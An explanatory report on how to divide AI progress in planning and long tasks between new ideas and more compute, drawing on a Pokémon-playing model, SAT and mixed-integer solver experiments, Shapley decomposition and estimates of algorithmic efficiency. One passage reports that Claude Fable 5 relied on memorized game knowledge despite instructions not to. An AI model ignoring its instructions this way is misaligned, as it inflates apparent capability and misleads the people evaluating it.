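# Distinguishing new ideas from computing power in AI planning and executive control

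## What is meant by planning, executive control and a conceptual advance?

AI systems have become much better at planning and at completing long tasks. Such gains can come from new methods, more computing power, better data or better engineering, and usually from several of these. Researchers who study AI progress try to work out how much each one contributed. This matters for forecasts because the growth of computing power depends on money and factories, whereas nobody can plan when a new idea will arrive. The contributions are hard to measure because the companies with the best systems publish little about how they build them.

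Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the model completed the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. The game takes a person about 25 hours to finish, and earlier Claude models had struggled with it even when engineers gave them extra tools.

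Outsiders do not know why. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The account of training in Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies the release, mentions public web pages, private datasets, text generated by other models and "substantial post-training", but not how much computing power was used.

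In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), an outside developer tried to check the result. Anthropic had published no protocol, so the developer wrote a program of about 800 lines that showed Fable 5 the screen and passed on its button presses. The model won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40, and the run ended at 2,000. In its reasoning, the developer found that Fable 5 had written down events before they appeared on screen, such as which creature the rival would pick, although its instructions told it not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon. Part of the performance was therefore recall, but recall can't explain all of it. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about a sister game, points out that every large language model has absorbed the walkthroughs, and the earlier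 ones still got stuck.

### Planning and executive control

*Planning* is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each possible action opens up further actions, so the possible futures form a branching tree, and much of the work is discarding bad branches early. *Executive control* includes planning and all the other abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. Psychologists also call these abilities executive functions.

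*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out a taxonomy of ten cognitive faculties and lists six abilities under executive functions. The table below pairs each ability with an episode from attempts by the models Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 to finish Pokémon Red, as described in the LessWrong post and its comments. The pairing is loose because most of the episodes involve several abilities.

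| Executive function | Definition | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting and maintenance | Setting goals and holding on to them | Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it should first find the switch, then wandered off after a ladder |
| Planning | Working out a sequence of future actions that achieves a goal | After losing to the last opponent, Opus 4.7 bought healing items before it tried again |
| Inhibitory control | Suppressing a habitual response in favour of one that suits the goal | Earlier models, when confused, used a move that took them out of a cave and wiped out their progress there |
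| Cognitive flexibility | Switching between tasks or ways of thinking | Opus 4.7 changed tactics sooner when stuck, and sometimes abandoned puzzles it could have solved |
| Conflict resolution | Settling contradictory information or competing goals | Opus 4.7 took a building labelled "Poké" for the shop because its roof was blue, then corrected itself on reaching the real shop |
| Working memory | Manipulating information internally in service of a goal | Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in one mansion, unable to match switches to the barriers they moved |

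Burnell and colleagues define these abilities by what a system achieves, not how it does so. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often keep the inner workings secret. They accept the awkward result that the same model looks more intelligent inside better software, much as a person would with a calculator. A higher planning score therefore shows that performance improved, but not why. A memorized solution, a longer search or a new training method could each raise the score, although the unpublished test questions that Burnell and colleagues call for would catch some of the memorizing.

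People can disagree even about which ability improved. Opus 4.6 was stuck for months on puzzles in which the player must push boulders onto floor switches. The LessWrong post attributes this to vision, saying that Opus 4.6 could not see the switches and Opus 4.7 could. One commenter disagreed, having seen Opus 4.6 notice the odd-looking tile and dismiss it as decoration, which is a failure of reasoning. Opus 4.7 also had new software tools when it finished the game in May 2026, and it had luckily thrown away the item that teaches the cave-escaping move.

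### How a language model is built and run

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers build it in two stages. In *pretraining*, a program runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. In *post-training*, developers teach the model to answer questions and use tools through example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. A *reasoning model* has been post-trained to write out long reasoning before it answers.

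A program runs the finished model by feeding it some text, adding the token it produces to that text, and repeating. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. The model can't use anything beyond that limit unless something saves it and feeds it back in, which is one job of the *harness*. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts.

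*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of text, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Running the model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, and this *inference compute* grows when the model reasons at length. *Infrastructure* means the chips, networks and systems software that let a method run at a given scale.

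### Where a gain can come from

A better result on a long task can thus have five causes. A new idea changes the method. More compute lets the same method run at a larger size or for longer. Better infrastructure makes such runs possible or cheaper. Better data changes what the model learns from. A better harness changes what surrounds the model without changing the model itself.

The harness is the least likely explanation for Fable 5, since Anthropic had removed aids. The model costs twice as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous flagship. That may point to a bigger network, but companies have other reasons to raise prices. Data probably helped somewhat, given the recall. The published material doesn't settle whether a new idea contributed.

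The causes of an improvement also tend to occur together. Carlini (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Opus 4.5 could write a working compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code), but one that could not handle any large real project. With Opus 4.6, a team of 16 copies of the model wrote a compiler that builds the Linux operating system, in two weeks and for just under $20,000. The new model was only part of the difference. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the files with an established compiler and the rest with Claude's, so that each agent could work on a different fault. Carlini reports no run of Opus 4.5 with that test program, so it is not known how far the older model would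 have got with it.

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that a clean separation exists even inside a laboratory. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) sorts developers by what they think matters most: architecture, pretraining data, post-training, engineering, or the text that goes into the model. Many laboratories divide their teams along these lines, but good choices in one camp depend on the others. The best way to filter pretraining data depends on what post-training will later try to bring out, and some changes to a network are worth making only because they suit the chips.

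### What counts as a conceptual advance

In this report, a *conceptual advance* is a new method or principle that lets a system do what the earlier method could not do at any practical scale, or that changes how the system's performance grows with compute.

Over wide ranges, a language model's error falls with compute roughly as E = A × C^(−α), where C is compute and the constants A and α depend on the method. Lowering A saves the same fraction of compute at every budget, while raising α saves a larger fraction as the budget increases and so changes how performance grows. A fixed fractional saving can be very valuable and still not meet the definition of a conceptual advance. It counts as *software progress*, which is any fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise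 under the old method to match the new one.

The Transformer easily qualifies as a conceptual advance. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and nearly all current language models use it. Earlier recurrent networks read text one token at a time and compressed what they had read into a fixed-size summary. In a Transformer, an operation called attention lets each token draw directly on every earlier one, and training can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Recurrent networks could not spread their work over thousands of processors in that way. Part of the Transformer's advantage is therefore that it suits parallel chips, so even in the clearest case of a conceptual advance, it is hard to separate the contribution of the idea from that of the computing infrastructure.

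The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length. A standard program writes the full table of comparisons to the chip's large, slow memory and reads it back. Tri Dao and colleagues' *FlashAttention* (2022) instead works through small blocks that fit in the fast memory beside the processor. It computes exactly the same result, and the arithmetic still grows with the square of the length, but less data moves to and from slow memory. For a text of L tokens, vectors of size d and fast memory of size M, the survey *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) gives this traffic as about L²d²/M, against Ld + L² for the standard program. With d = 64 and room for 50,000 numbers in fast memory, that is roughly a twelfth of the traffic, ignoring constants. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the speed-up at two to three times.

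Whether FlashAttention is a conceptual advance depends on the definition. Under the working definition it is infrastructure, because it changes neither the model's answers nor the growth law. The FlashAttention paper, however, describes accounting for memory traffic as a "missing principle". That principle was new to this area of AI but already in use elsewhere, including in database software that the paper cites. The unit of measurement also matters, since FlashAttention does not reduce the FLOP count but cuts hours on a chip by half or more.

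Whether mixture-of-experts counts as a conceptual advance depends on facts that are still uncertain. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses a small share of its parameters at a time. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a formula for the compute this saves compared with a "dense" model, which has no such experts. At 10²² FLOP, the formula predicts a saving of more than sevenfold when about 3% of experts are active, and the saving grows with the compute budget. If that growth holds, mixture-of-experts qualifies. However, the sevenfold figure is an extrapolation, because the paper fitted the formula only to designs with savings below sixfold and held back those with higher savings to test it. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which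 extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law and leave its exponent alone. Under those conditions, the saving could be large but would stay roughly constant as the budget grows, so mixture-of-experts would not qualify.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities this way for competing models. When a request to Fable 5 looks like such an attempt, a weaker model handles it. Distillation was a conceptual advance when it was new, but using it today transfers existing capabilities, and the student's gains come from data. The student needs less compute to gain these capabilities than the teacher did, which looks like a leap in efficiency only if one doesn't count the teacher's compute.

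Whether a larger context window counts as a conceptual advance depends on how the developer achieved it. Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens. With ordinary attention, a window ten times as long requires a hundred times as many comparisons. A developer can handle these with more chips, compute them more efficiently with FlashAttention, or use approximate forms of attention that lose some quality. A method that avoided the quadratic growth without losing quality would be a conceptual advance. A long window is also not the same as good working memory. In the outside replication of the Pokémon run, the harness discarded old screenshots every 20 turns, and Fable 5 managed with summaries and its own notes.

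### "The Bitter Lesson"

The classic case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher whose project lasts a few years treats the available computer as fixed and improves the program by building in human knowledge. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and somebody with a general method and a far bigger computer overtakes the program.

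Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern two decades later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

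Ideas still matter in Sutton's account. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and both are ideas that somebody had to invent and make work. Search alone was not enough for Go, where learning from self-play to judge positions also mattered. Modern vision networks still have a human insight built in, convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. In speech recognition, the conceptual advance was finding a way to exploit computing power as it grew plentiful. Sutton's summary of that case says only that "a means was found" to do so.

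Sutton objects to ideas that store what people already know. He favours ideas that turn extra compute into extra ability, which is close to the working definition's condition about growth. His essay is limited as evidence because it rests on a few successes picked in hindsight and leaves out general methods that used a lot of compute and led nowhere. It also gives no timetable, so a method full of human knowledge could stay ahead for years without contradicting it. But if Sutton is broadly right, it becomes harder to tell how much progress is due to ideas, because the most valuable ones will show most of their benefit only on large computers. Those benefits will arrive at the same time as the hardware, and an outsider could easily give the hardware all the credit.

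## How can an improvement be divided between ideas and computing power?

Ideas and hardware usually improve together, but an experimenter can separate their effects by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Such crossover experiments are rare because they need the old software and the old machines in working order. The best examples come from search and optimisation, where researchers have kept standard test problems for decades.

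### Old programs on new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports a crossover on SAT solvers. These programs take a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and must either find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. Programmers can express many planning problems as such a formula, with a variable for each possible action at each step.

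The experiment compared two teams of solvers. The hardware team had solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 running on a computer from 2019. The software team had one solver from 2016 and two from 2019 running on a Pentium III from 1999. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

The two teams tied at 124 problems solved, counting a problem as solved if any member of the team solved it. On average, members of the software team solved slightly more problems than members of the hardware team, about 94 against 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues interpret the result similarly in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

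Fichte and colleagues also ran old solvers on the old computer and new solvers on the new one, so they tested both generations of solvers on both computers. The table shows how many problems at least one of the three solvers solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

New hardware alone adds 37 solved problems to the original 87, and new solvers alone also add 37. If the two gains added up, the new solvers would solve 161 problems on the new computer. They solve 198, and neither change by itself explains the extra 37. The true excess could well be larger, because the new solvers had almost no problems left to solve.

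Some solvers benefited much more from the new hardware than others. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, only went from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, went from 77 to 195. It solved fewer problems on the old computer than Siege did on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because it was tuned for modern chips.

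The paper's most extreme case involves solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in the same style and without hardware tricks. One of them uses DPLL, the standard method of the early 1990s, which guesses values one at a time and backs up when a guess fails. It solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, though it isn't clear why it solved fewer on the faster machine. With a preprocessor, also by Knuth, that simplifies the formula before the search begins, DPLL solved 4 problems on the old computer and 45 on the new one. Neither the preprocessor nor the new computer helped alone, but together they let DPLL solve about 40 more problems.

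The choice of problems and solvers probably makes the combined effect look smaller than it was. Fichte and colleagues left out parallel solvers, which the old computer could not have exploited, and recent competition problems that were too large for it. New software and new hardware depend on each other most in these cases. They also used a modern operating system on both machines and recompiled old solvers with a modern compiler wherever they had the source code, so the comparison doesn't measure any gain from better compilers.

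### When nobody can run half of the experiment

A linear program is a problem of finding the numbers that minimise a quantity while satisfying linear constraints. In a mixed-integer linear program, some of the numbers must also be whole. This makes the problem much harder, because the solver has to search a branching tree of choices. Companies use these programs to plan timetables, deliveries and power supply.

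In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared the fastest solvers of about 2001 with those of about 2020. The new solvers do not run on the old 32-bit machines, so they ran both generations of software on a modern computer and measured the hardware separately. One old solver ran 33 linear programs on a Pentium III and again on the modern machine, which was 21 times as fast on average, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. A second test, with a different algorithm, gave an average of 20, but only half that when other work kept the rest of the modern processor busy.

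On the same hardware, the new solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. Koch and colleagues multiply these figures by 20 to account for faster hardware, which gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

That multiplication assumes that the new solvers gained as much from 20 years of hardware as the old ones did. Nobody could test this, because it would require running the new solvers on the old machine. The new solvers may have gained more, because they use memory and processor instructions that old computers lacked. They may also have gained less, because most of the new ideas for mixed-integer programs shrink the search tree, while recent hardware has mainly added processor cores, which help by searching more branches at once. Extra cores do little for problems solved without any branching, and the new solvers finished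 25 of 339 problems that way, compared with 2 for the old solvers.

How well software suits the hardware can also change. In 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, because the mathematics inside a solver was poorly suited to them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that GPUs are becoming more effective at solving linear programs.

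The factor of 50 covers only the 105 of 339 problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours. One standard collection of 240 problems included 149 that no old solver could solve in a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers averaged 104 seconds (geometric mean) on those problems.

Analysts often record the time limit as the solving time for such failures, or a multiple of it as a penalty. The results then depend heavily on the limit and the penalty. From the same runs, Koch and colleagues get a speed-up of 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. If each failure at 24 hours counts as a hundred times the limit, the speed-up becomes 8,125. Without a penalty, a time limit makes weak solvers look better than they are, because one that would have needed a month appears to need only the limit. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of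 Neural Networks* (2020), point this out about an earlier benchmark for optimisation software. They add that its designer headed a solver company and had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

More computing time would have helped the old solvers little, since they solved only 14 more problems in 24 hours than in 2. Koch and colleagues find that when a mixed-integer problem first becomes solvable, it is almost always because of a better algorithm. Hardware and algorithms then both speed up the solution until the problem counts as easy, and after that most of the gains come from hardware. The split between ideas and computing power therefore depends on how close the test problems are to the limit of what solvers can do.

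Koch and colleagues do not divide the factor of 50 among individual ideas. Companies do not reveal everything they add to their solvers, and the parts depend on one another. When one step removes some variables from a problem, another step may be able to remove more. Other parts overlap, so if an engineer switches one off, the rest make up some of the loss.

### How to share a joint effect

Suppose a planning system solves 100 test tasks. It would solve 150 with new hardware alone, 120 with a new idea alone, and 300 with both. It is difficult to say how much of the 200-task gain is due to the idea.

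The division depends on whether the hardware or the idea is added first. If the hardware comes first, it adds 50 tasks and the idea then adds 150. If the idea comes first, it adds 20 tasks and the hardware then adds 180.

The *Shapley decomposition* averages over the possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the winnings of a coalition among its members, and analysts now use it on AI progress too, in one case on 809 models. In this example it gives:

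- Hardware: (50 + 180) / 2 = 115 tasks
- Idea: (20 + 150) / 2 = 85 tasks

These shares add up to 200 tasks, but they don't show how much of the gain required both causes. Hardware alone accounts for 50 tasks and the idea alone for 20, so the other 130 come from the interaction between them. The Shapley rule gives each cause half of those 130 tasks, or 65.

Shapley proved that only his rule meets four reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two causes that always contribute the same amount must get the same share, and a cause that never contributes anything must get none. Finally, if an analyst adds two sets of results together, the shares must add together too. Two people who accept these conditions and agree on the four measurements and the list of causes will calculate the same shares.

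The equal split of the interaction is still a convention. No experiment could show that 65 of the 130 joint tasks are due to the hardware, because removing either cause would lose all 130.

Some practical questions have definite answers that do not involve Shapley shares. Without the idea, the developer would lose 150 of the 300 tasks, and without the hardware it would lose 180. Those losses add up to 330, more than the whole gain, because each includes the interaction. Somebody deciding whether to fund research on the idea needs the figure of 150 and has no use for the Shapley share of 85.

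The shares also depend on how the analyst measures the gain. In the SAT experiment, hardware and software get equal shares if the analyst counts the problems each team solved, but software gets 55% if the analyst uses the average per solver. In the invented example, hardware's share rises from 57.5% to about 60% if the analyst uses ratios (a threefold improvement) instead of differences (200 more tasks).

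The list of causes matters more. Suppose the new hardware consists of faster chips and a faster network, each useless without the other. Counting them separately gives three causes and six possible orders, although the system is the same. The idea adds 150 tasks in the two orders where it comes last and 20 in the other four, so its share falls from 85 to about 63. If the analyst instead splits the idea into two parts that need each other, the parts together get about 107, more than half of the gain. An analyst could probably justify any of these lists.

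### Compute-equivalent gain

Task counts are hard to compare over many years because researchers have to replace each test once AI systems reach full marks on it. Studies of AI progress therefore usually report a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C / f(C).

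The function follows from the power law for a model's error. Suppose the old method's error is A₁ × C^(−α₁) and the new method's is A₂ × C^(−α₂), leaving aside the part of the error that no model can remove. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂).

If the old and new methods have equal exponents, C cancels and the gain is the same at any amount of compute. A new method with a larger exponent is a *scale-dependent innovation*, because its gain grows with compute.

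As an invented case, take a method whose gain is 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and doubles with every tenfold rise in compute.

| Compute under the old method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute under the new method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁹ | 8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²⁰ | 16 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²¹ | 32 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²² | 64 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²³ | 128 | 7.8 × 10²⁰ |

The gain rises from 4 in the top row to 128 in the bottom row only because the developer uses more compute, without any further idea. A doubling for every tenfold rise in compute is plausible, since the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to recurrent networks and Transformers imply a factor of about 1.9.

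The same formula gives the invented method a gain of 1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it offers no advantage there, and at smaller scales it is worse than the old method. A researcher who tried it at 10¹⁵ FLOP would probably discard it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if researchers knew a gain was constant, they could measure it with one experiment at any scale, but a changing gain requires experiments at many scales.

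The research group Epoch AI multiplies the compute of a training run by the gain to get *effective compute*, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. If the gain depends on scale, its size also depends on whether the analyst starts from the old method's compute or the new method's. In the invented case, the new method can match a 10²³ FLOP run of the old method with 128 times less compute. But if the developer uses 10²³ FLOP on the new method, the old method would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match the result, so effective compute is roughly 1,000 times actual compute. Published gains are comparable only if they use the same starting point.

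Distillation doesn't fit the concept of effective compute well, partly because the compute used to train the teacher model isn't counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Effective compute should show how far a developer could get by using the method at full scale. The apparent gain of more than 30 times doesn't show this, because a student trained with the teacher's whole compute budget would not match a model trained without distillation on 30 times that budget.

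### Compared with which old method?

A compute-equivalent gain compares two methods, so the rate of progress depends on which old method the analyst chooses as the reference. In the invented case, suppose the developer adopts the new method once and then raises compute tenfold every year. The gain over the old method doubles every year, but an analyst who used the developer's current method as the reference would find no progress. An outsider who saw only the first measurement might conclude that the developer was steadily making discoveries.

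Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic version. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. The gain over recurrent networks grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over dense Transformers stays at a factor of two because they assume that mixture-of-experts saves a constant factor of two. If the saving grows with scale, as *Towards Greater Leverage* and another study that Forethought cites suggest, the gain over dense Transformers would also grow. The rate would still depend on which reference is chosen.

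In terms of the crossover experiment, the rise from 4 to 128 is an interaction because it needs both the new method and the extra compute. Two analysts can measure correctly and still attribute this interaction differently. One who measures at the largest scale and calls the whole gain algorithmic attributes it to the idea, while one who measures at 10¹⁸ FLOP and credits compute with all gains beyond that scale attributes it to the hardware.

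Interactions between ideas cause a similar problem. Researchers often estimate the value of each part of a model by removing only that part. Gundlach and colleagues changed four parts of a modern Transformer back to older versions. Multiplying the effects of the individual changes gave an estimate that the modern design was 3.55 times as efficient as the old one, but changing all four parts at once showed that it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Each individual change also loses the benefit of that part working with the others. Multiplying the losses counts this shared benefit more than once, much as the losses of 150 and 180 tasks add up to more than the total gain.

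The size of the mismatch is uncertain, though. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives a combined difference of 2.7 times, which is much closer to the prediction.

### Engineering that keeps chips busy

Chips do no useful arithmetic while they wait for data, and they wait more in larger clusters. Engineers track this through utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that a training run achieves. A lot of engineering work goes into keeping utilisation from falling, and this work is easy to count twice.

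Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), imagines a company whose training runs at 60% utilisation. It buys more chips, but communication problems in the larger cluster reduce utilisation to 40%. Its engineers then find a clever way to bring it back to 60%. Suppose the company went from 10,000 chips to 20,000. Its useful compute would have doubled, from the equivalent of 6,000 fully busy chips to 12,000. An analyst who credited the purchase with a factor of 2 and the engineers with a factor of 1.5 would wrongly report a threefold gain.

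The analyst can account for the doubling consistently in two ways. The first credits the chips with what they would have delivered without the engineers, which is 8,000 compared with 6,000, or a factor of 1.33, and credits the engineers with the remaining factor of 1.5. The second attributes the whole doubling to compute, because utilisation ended where it started. Byrnes prefers the second, but it hides the engineers' contribution, without which the company would have had a third less useful compute.

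Byrnes is responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that AI companies constantly find "compute multipliers", which include both changes to a model's architecture and better ways of running it on the hardware. Amodei guessed that their combined effect had reached about fourfold a year. Byrnes doubts that new learning methods could account for that much, and suspects that the companies' compute figures also include some of the engineering.

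This is a guess about what Amodei counted, and Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models. Amodei explained the multipliers in dollars, and the engineers' savings are real when measured that way. The mistake occurs only if someone multiplies those savings by a compute figure that already includes them.

Published utilisation figures fit Byrnes's view that engineers work hard just to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grow. A comment under the post, written mostly by Claude, gives 30% for a run on a single chip in 2019, 46% for about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39% for 32,000 chips in 2025. The highest figure is 55%, from 2024. Utilisation changed by less than a factor of two while clusters grew by a factor of thousands. The figures don't show how far it would have fallen without the engineering, so the engineers' contribution can't be measured from them.

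Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, so a company at 40% can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most. This kind of work therefore cannot produce exponential gains for long on fixed hardware, but it can recur whenever the hardware changes.

Low-precision arithmetic is harder to assign to either ideas or hardware. A new chip may calculate much faster with less precise numbers, but training can go wrong at low precision unless somebody adapts the method. In another of Byrnes's examples, a company buys such chips, its staff make low precision work, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Neither the chips' low-precision feature nor the adaptation would have been useful without the other, as with Knuth's preprocessor. Byrnes counts the gain as hardware because an outsider would see only that the company had switched to chips with more FLOP per dollar.

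### Tasks that the old method cannot do

A compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method would reach the target with enough compute. A program that always chooses the move that brings it closest to its goal will never solve a puzzle in which the first move has to lead away from the goal, even on a faster chip. If a new program solves the puzzle by looking several moves ahead, no amount of compute C lets the old program match it, so f(C) has no value. Gundlach and colleagues note the same problem for any method whose performance levels off below the target.

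If such a gain is counted as infinite, a single task of this kind makes the average over a set of tasks infinite too. Leaving those tasks out keeps the average finite but omits what may be the most important part of the improvement.

It is often unclear whether a method can never succeed or whether nobody has run it for long enough. The old mixed-integer solvers search systematically, so with enough time and memory they would presumably have solved many of the 149 problems they failed to solve. The old solvers needed more than a day on these problems and the new ones about 104 seconds, so the average speed-up is at least 830. Koch and colleagues consider it misleading to present this lower bound as an estimate of the speed-up. They instead report a speed-up of 50 on the problems that both generations solved, and the 62% of problems that only the new generation could solve.

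When a once-impossible task becomes possible, the reason is not always a new idea. In 2008, researchers published a linear program with 29 million columns that no existing solver could handle, partly because the suitable algorithms needed at least 256 gigabytes of memory, which few computers had at the time. In 2009, one solver finished it in 139 days. About ten years later, newer software on a larger computer took 16.5 hours, which is about 200 times faster, but that figure does not include the earlier step from unsolvable to solved.

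## How much of the progress in language models comes from new algorithms?

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a much-cited 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that better algorithms made the pretraining of language models about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain came from two changes, introduced in 2017 and 2022, whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. Other researchers think that better data accounts for much of the gain.

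### The 22,000-fold estimate

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so analysts usually estimate it as the part of the improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity. Both estimates are weak in the same way, because they include the effects of anything the analyst fails to measure.

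Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models and had the details they needed for about 231. They judged each model by its perplexity on Wikipedia articles or on an older standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not been trained on. A perplexity of 20 means that its predictions are about as good as a guess among 20 equally likely tokens. In simplified form, they fitted this formula to the logarithm of perplexity, L:

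L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) treat a later model as if it had more parameters and data than it really had, so the rates a and b measure progress. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so adding a and b gives the yearly growth in effective compute from better methods.

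The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 per year.

Ho and colleagues got 22,000 by extending a slightly faster rate, the median from their ten best versions, over 2014 to 2023. (Later papers usually give the dates as 2012 to 2023.) Because the rate compounds, the total is far less certain than the rate. Over the same period, one end of the interval would give a total of about 230, and the other about 34 million. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000.

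Their results attribute most of the progress to scale rather than to new algorithms. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, and a Shapley decomposition attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets. Between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, algorithms accounted for only about 7% of the improvement.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that they obviously don't, and that this can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the developers with the most data, who are probably the best funded, also have the best methods. Both improve their models, but an analyst who has recorded only the data will attribute all of the gain to it and underestimate progress in methods. Alternatively,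 a developer with excellent methods may be able to lead the field without paying for a huge dataset. Large datasets then look less useful than they are, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when good methods tended to go with large datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and at 93% when they tended to go with small ones (a correlation of −0.5).

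One piece of evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. In experiments that hold the method fixed and vary the amount of data, β is about 0.37, but in the 2024 fit it is about 0.04. The fit determines the product of β and b, so a β nine times too small makes b nine times too large. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000 would shrink to about 3. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the size of the models in its dataset.

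### Rebuilding the gain from experiments

Historical data can't show which inventions produced the gain, so Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce it experimentally. They began with ablations, changing one part of a model back to an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Their test model was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

| Part of the model | Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
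|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers) | From after each layer to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters in training) | From SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding (how the network represents word order) | From sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function (a non-linear step inside each layer) | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
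| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of the adjustments changes during training) | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubles efficiency, and their gains overlap. The team also compared a modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual recurrent design before 2017. If the separate gains multiplied, the Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

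Some inventions were too hard to test at this size, so their figures are rough ones from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Everything combined came to about 76, and 22,000 is nearly 300 times that.

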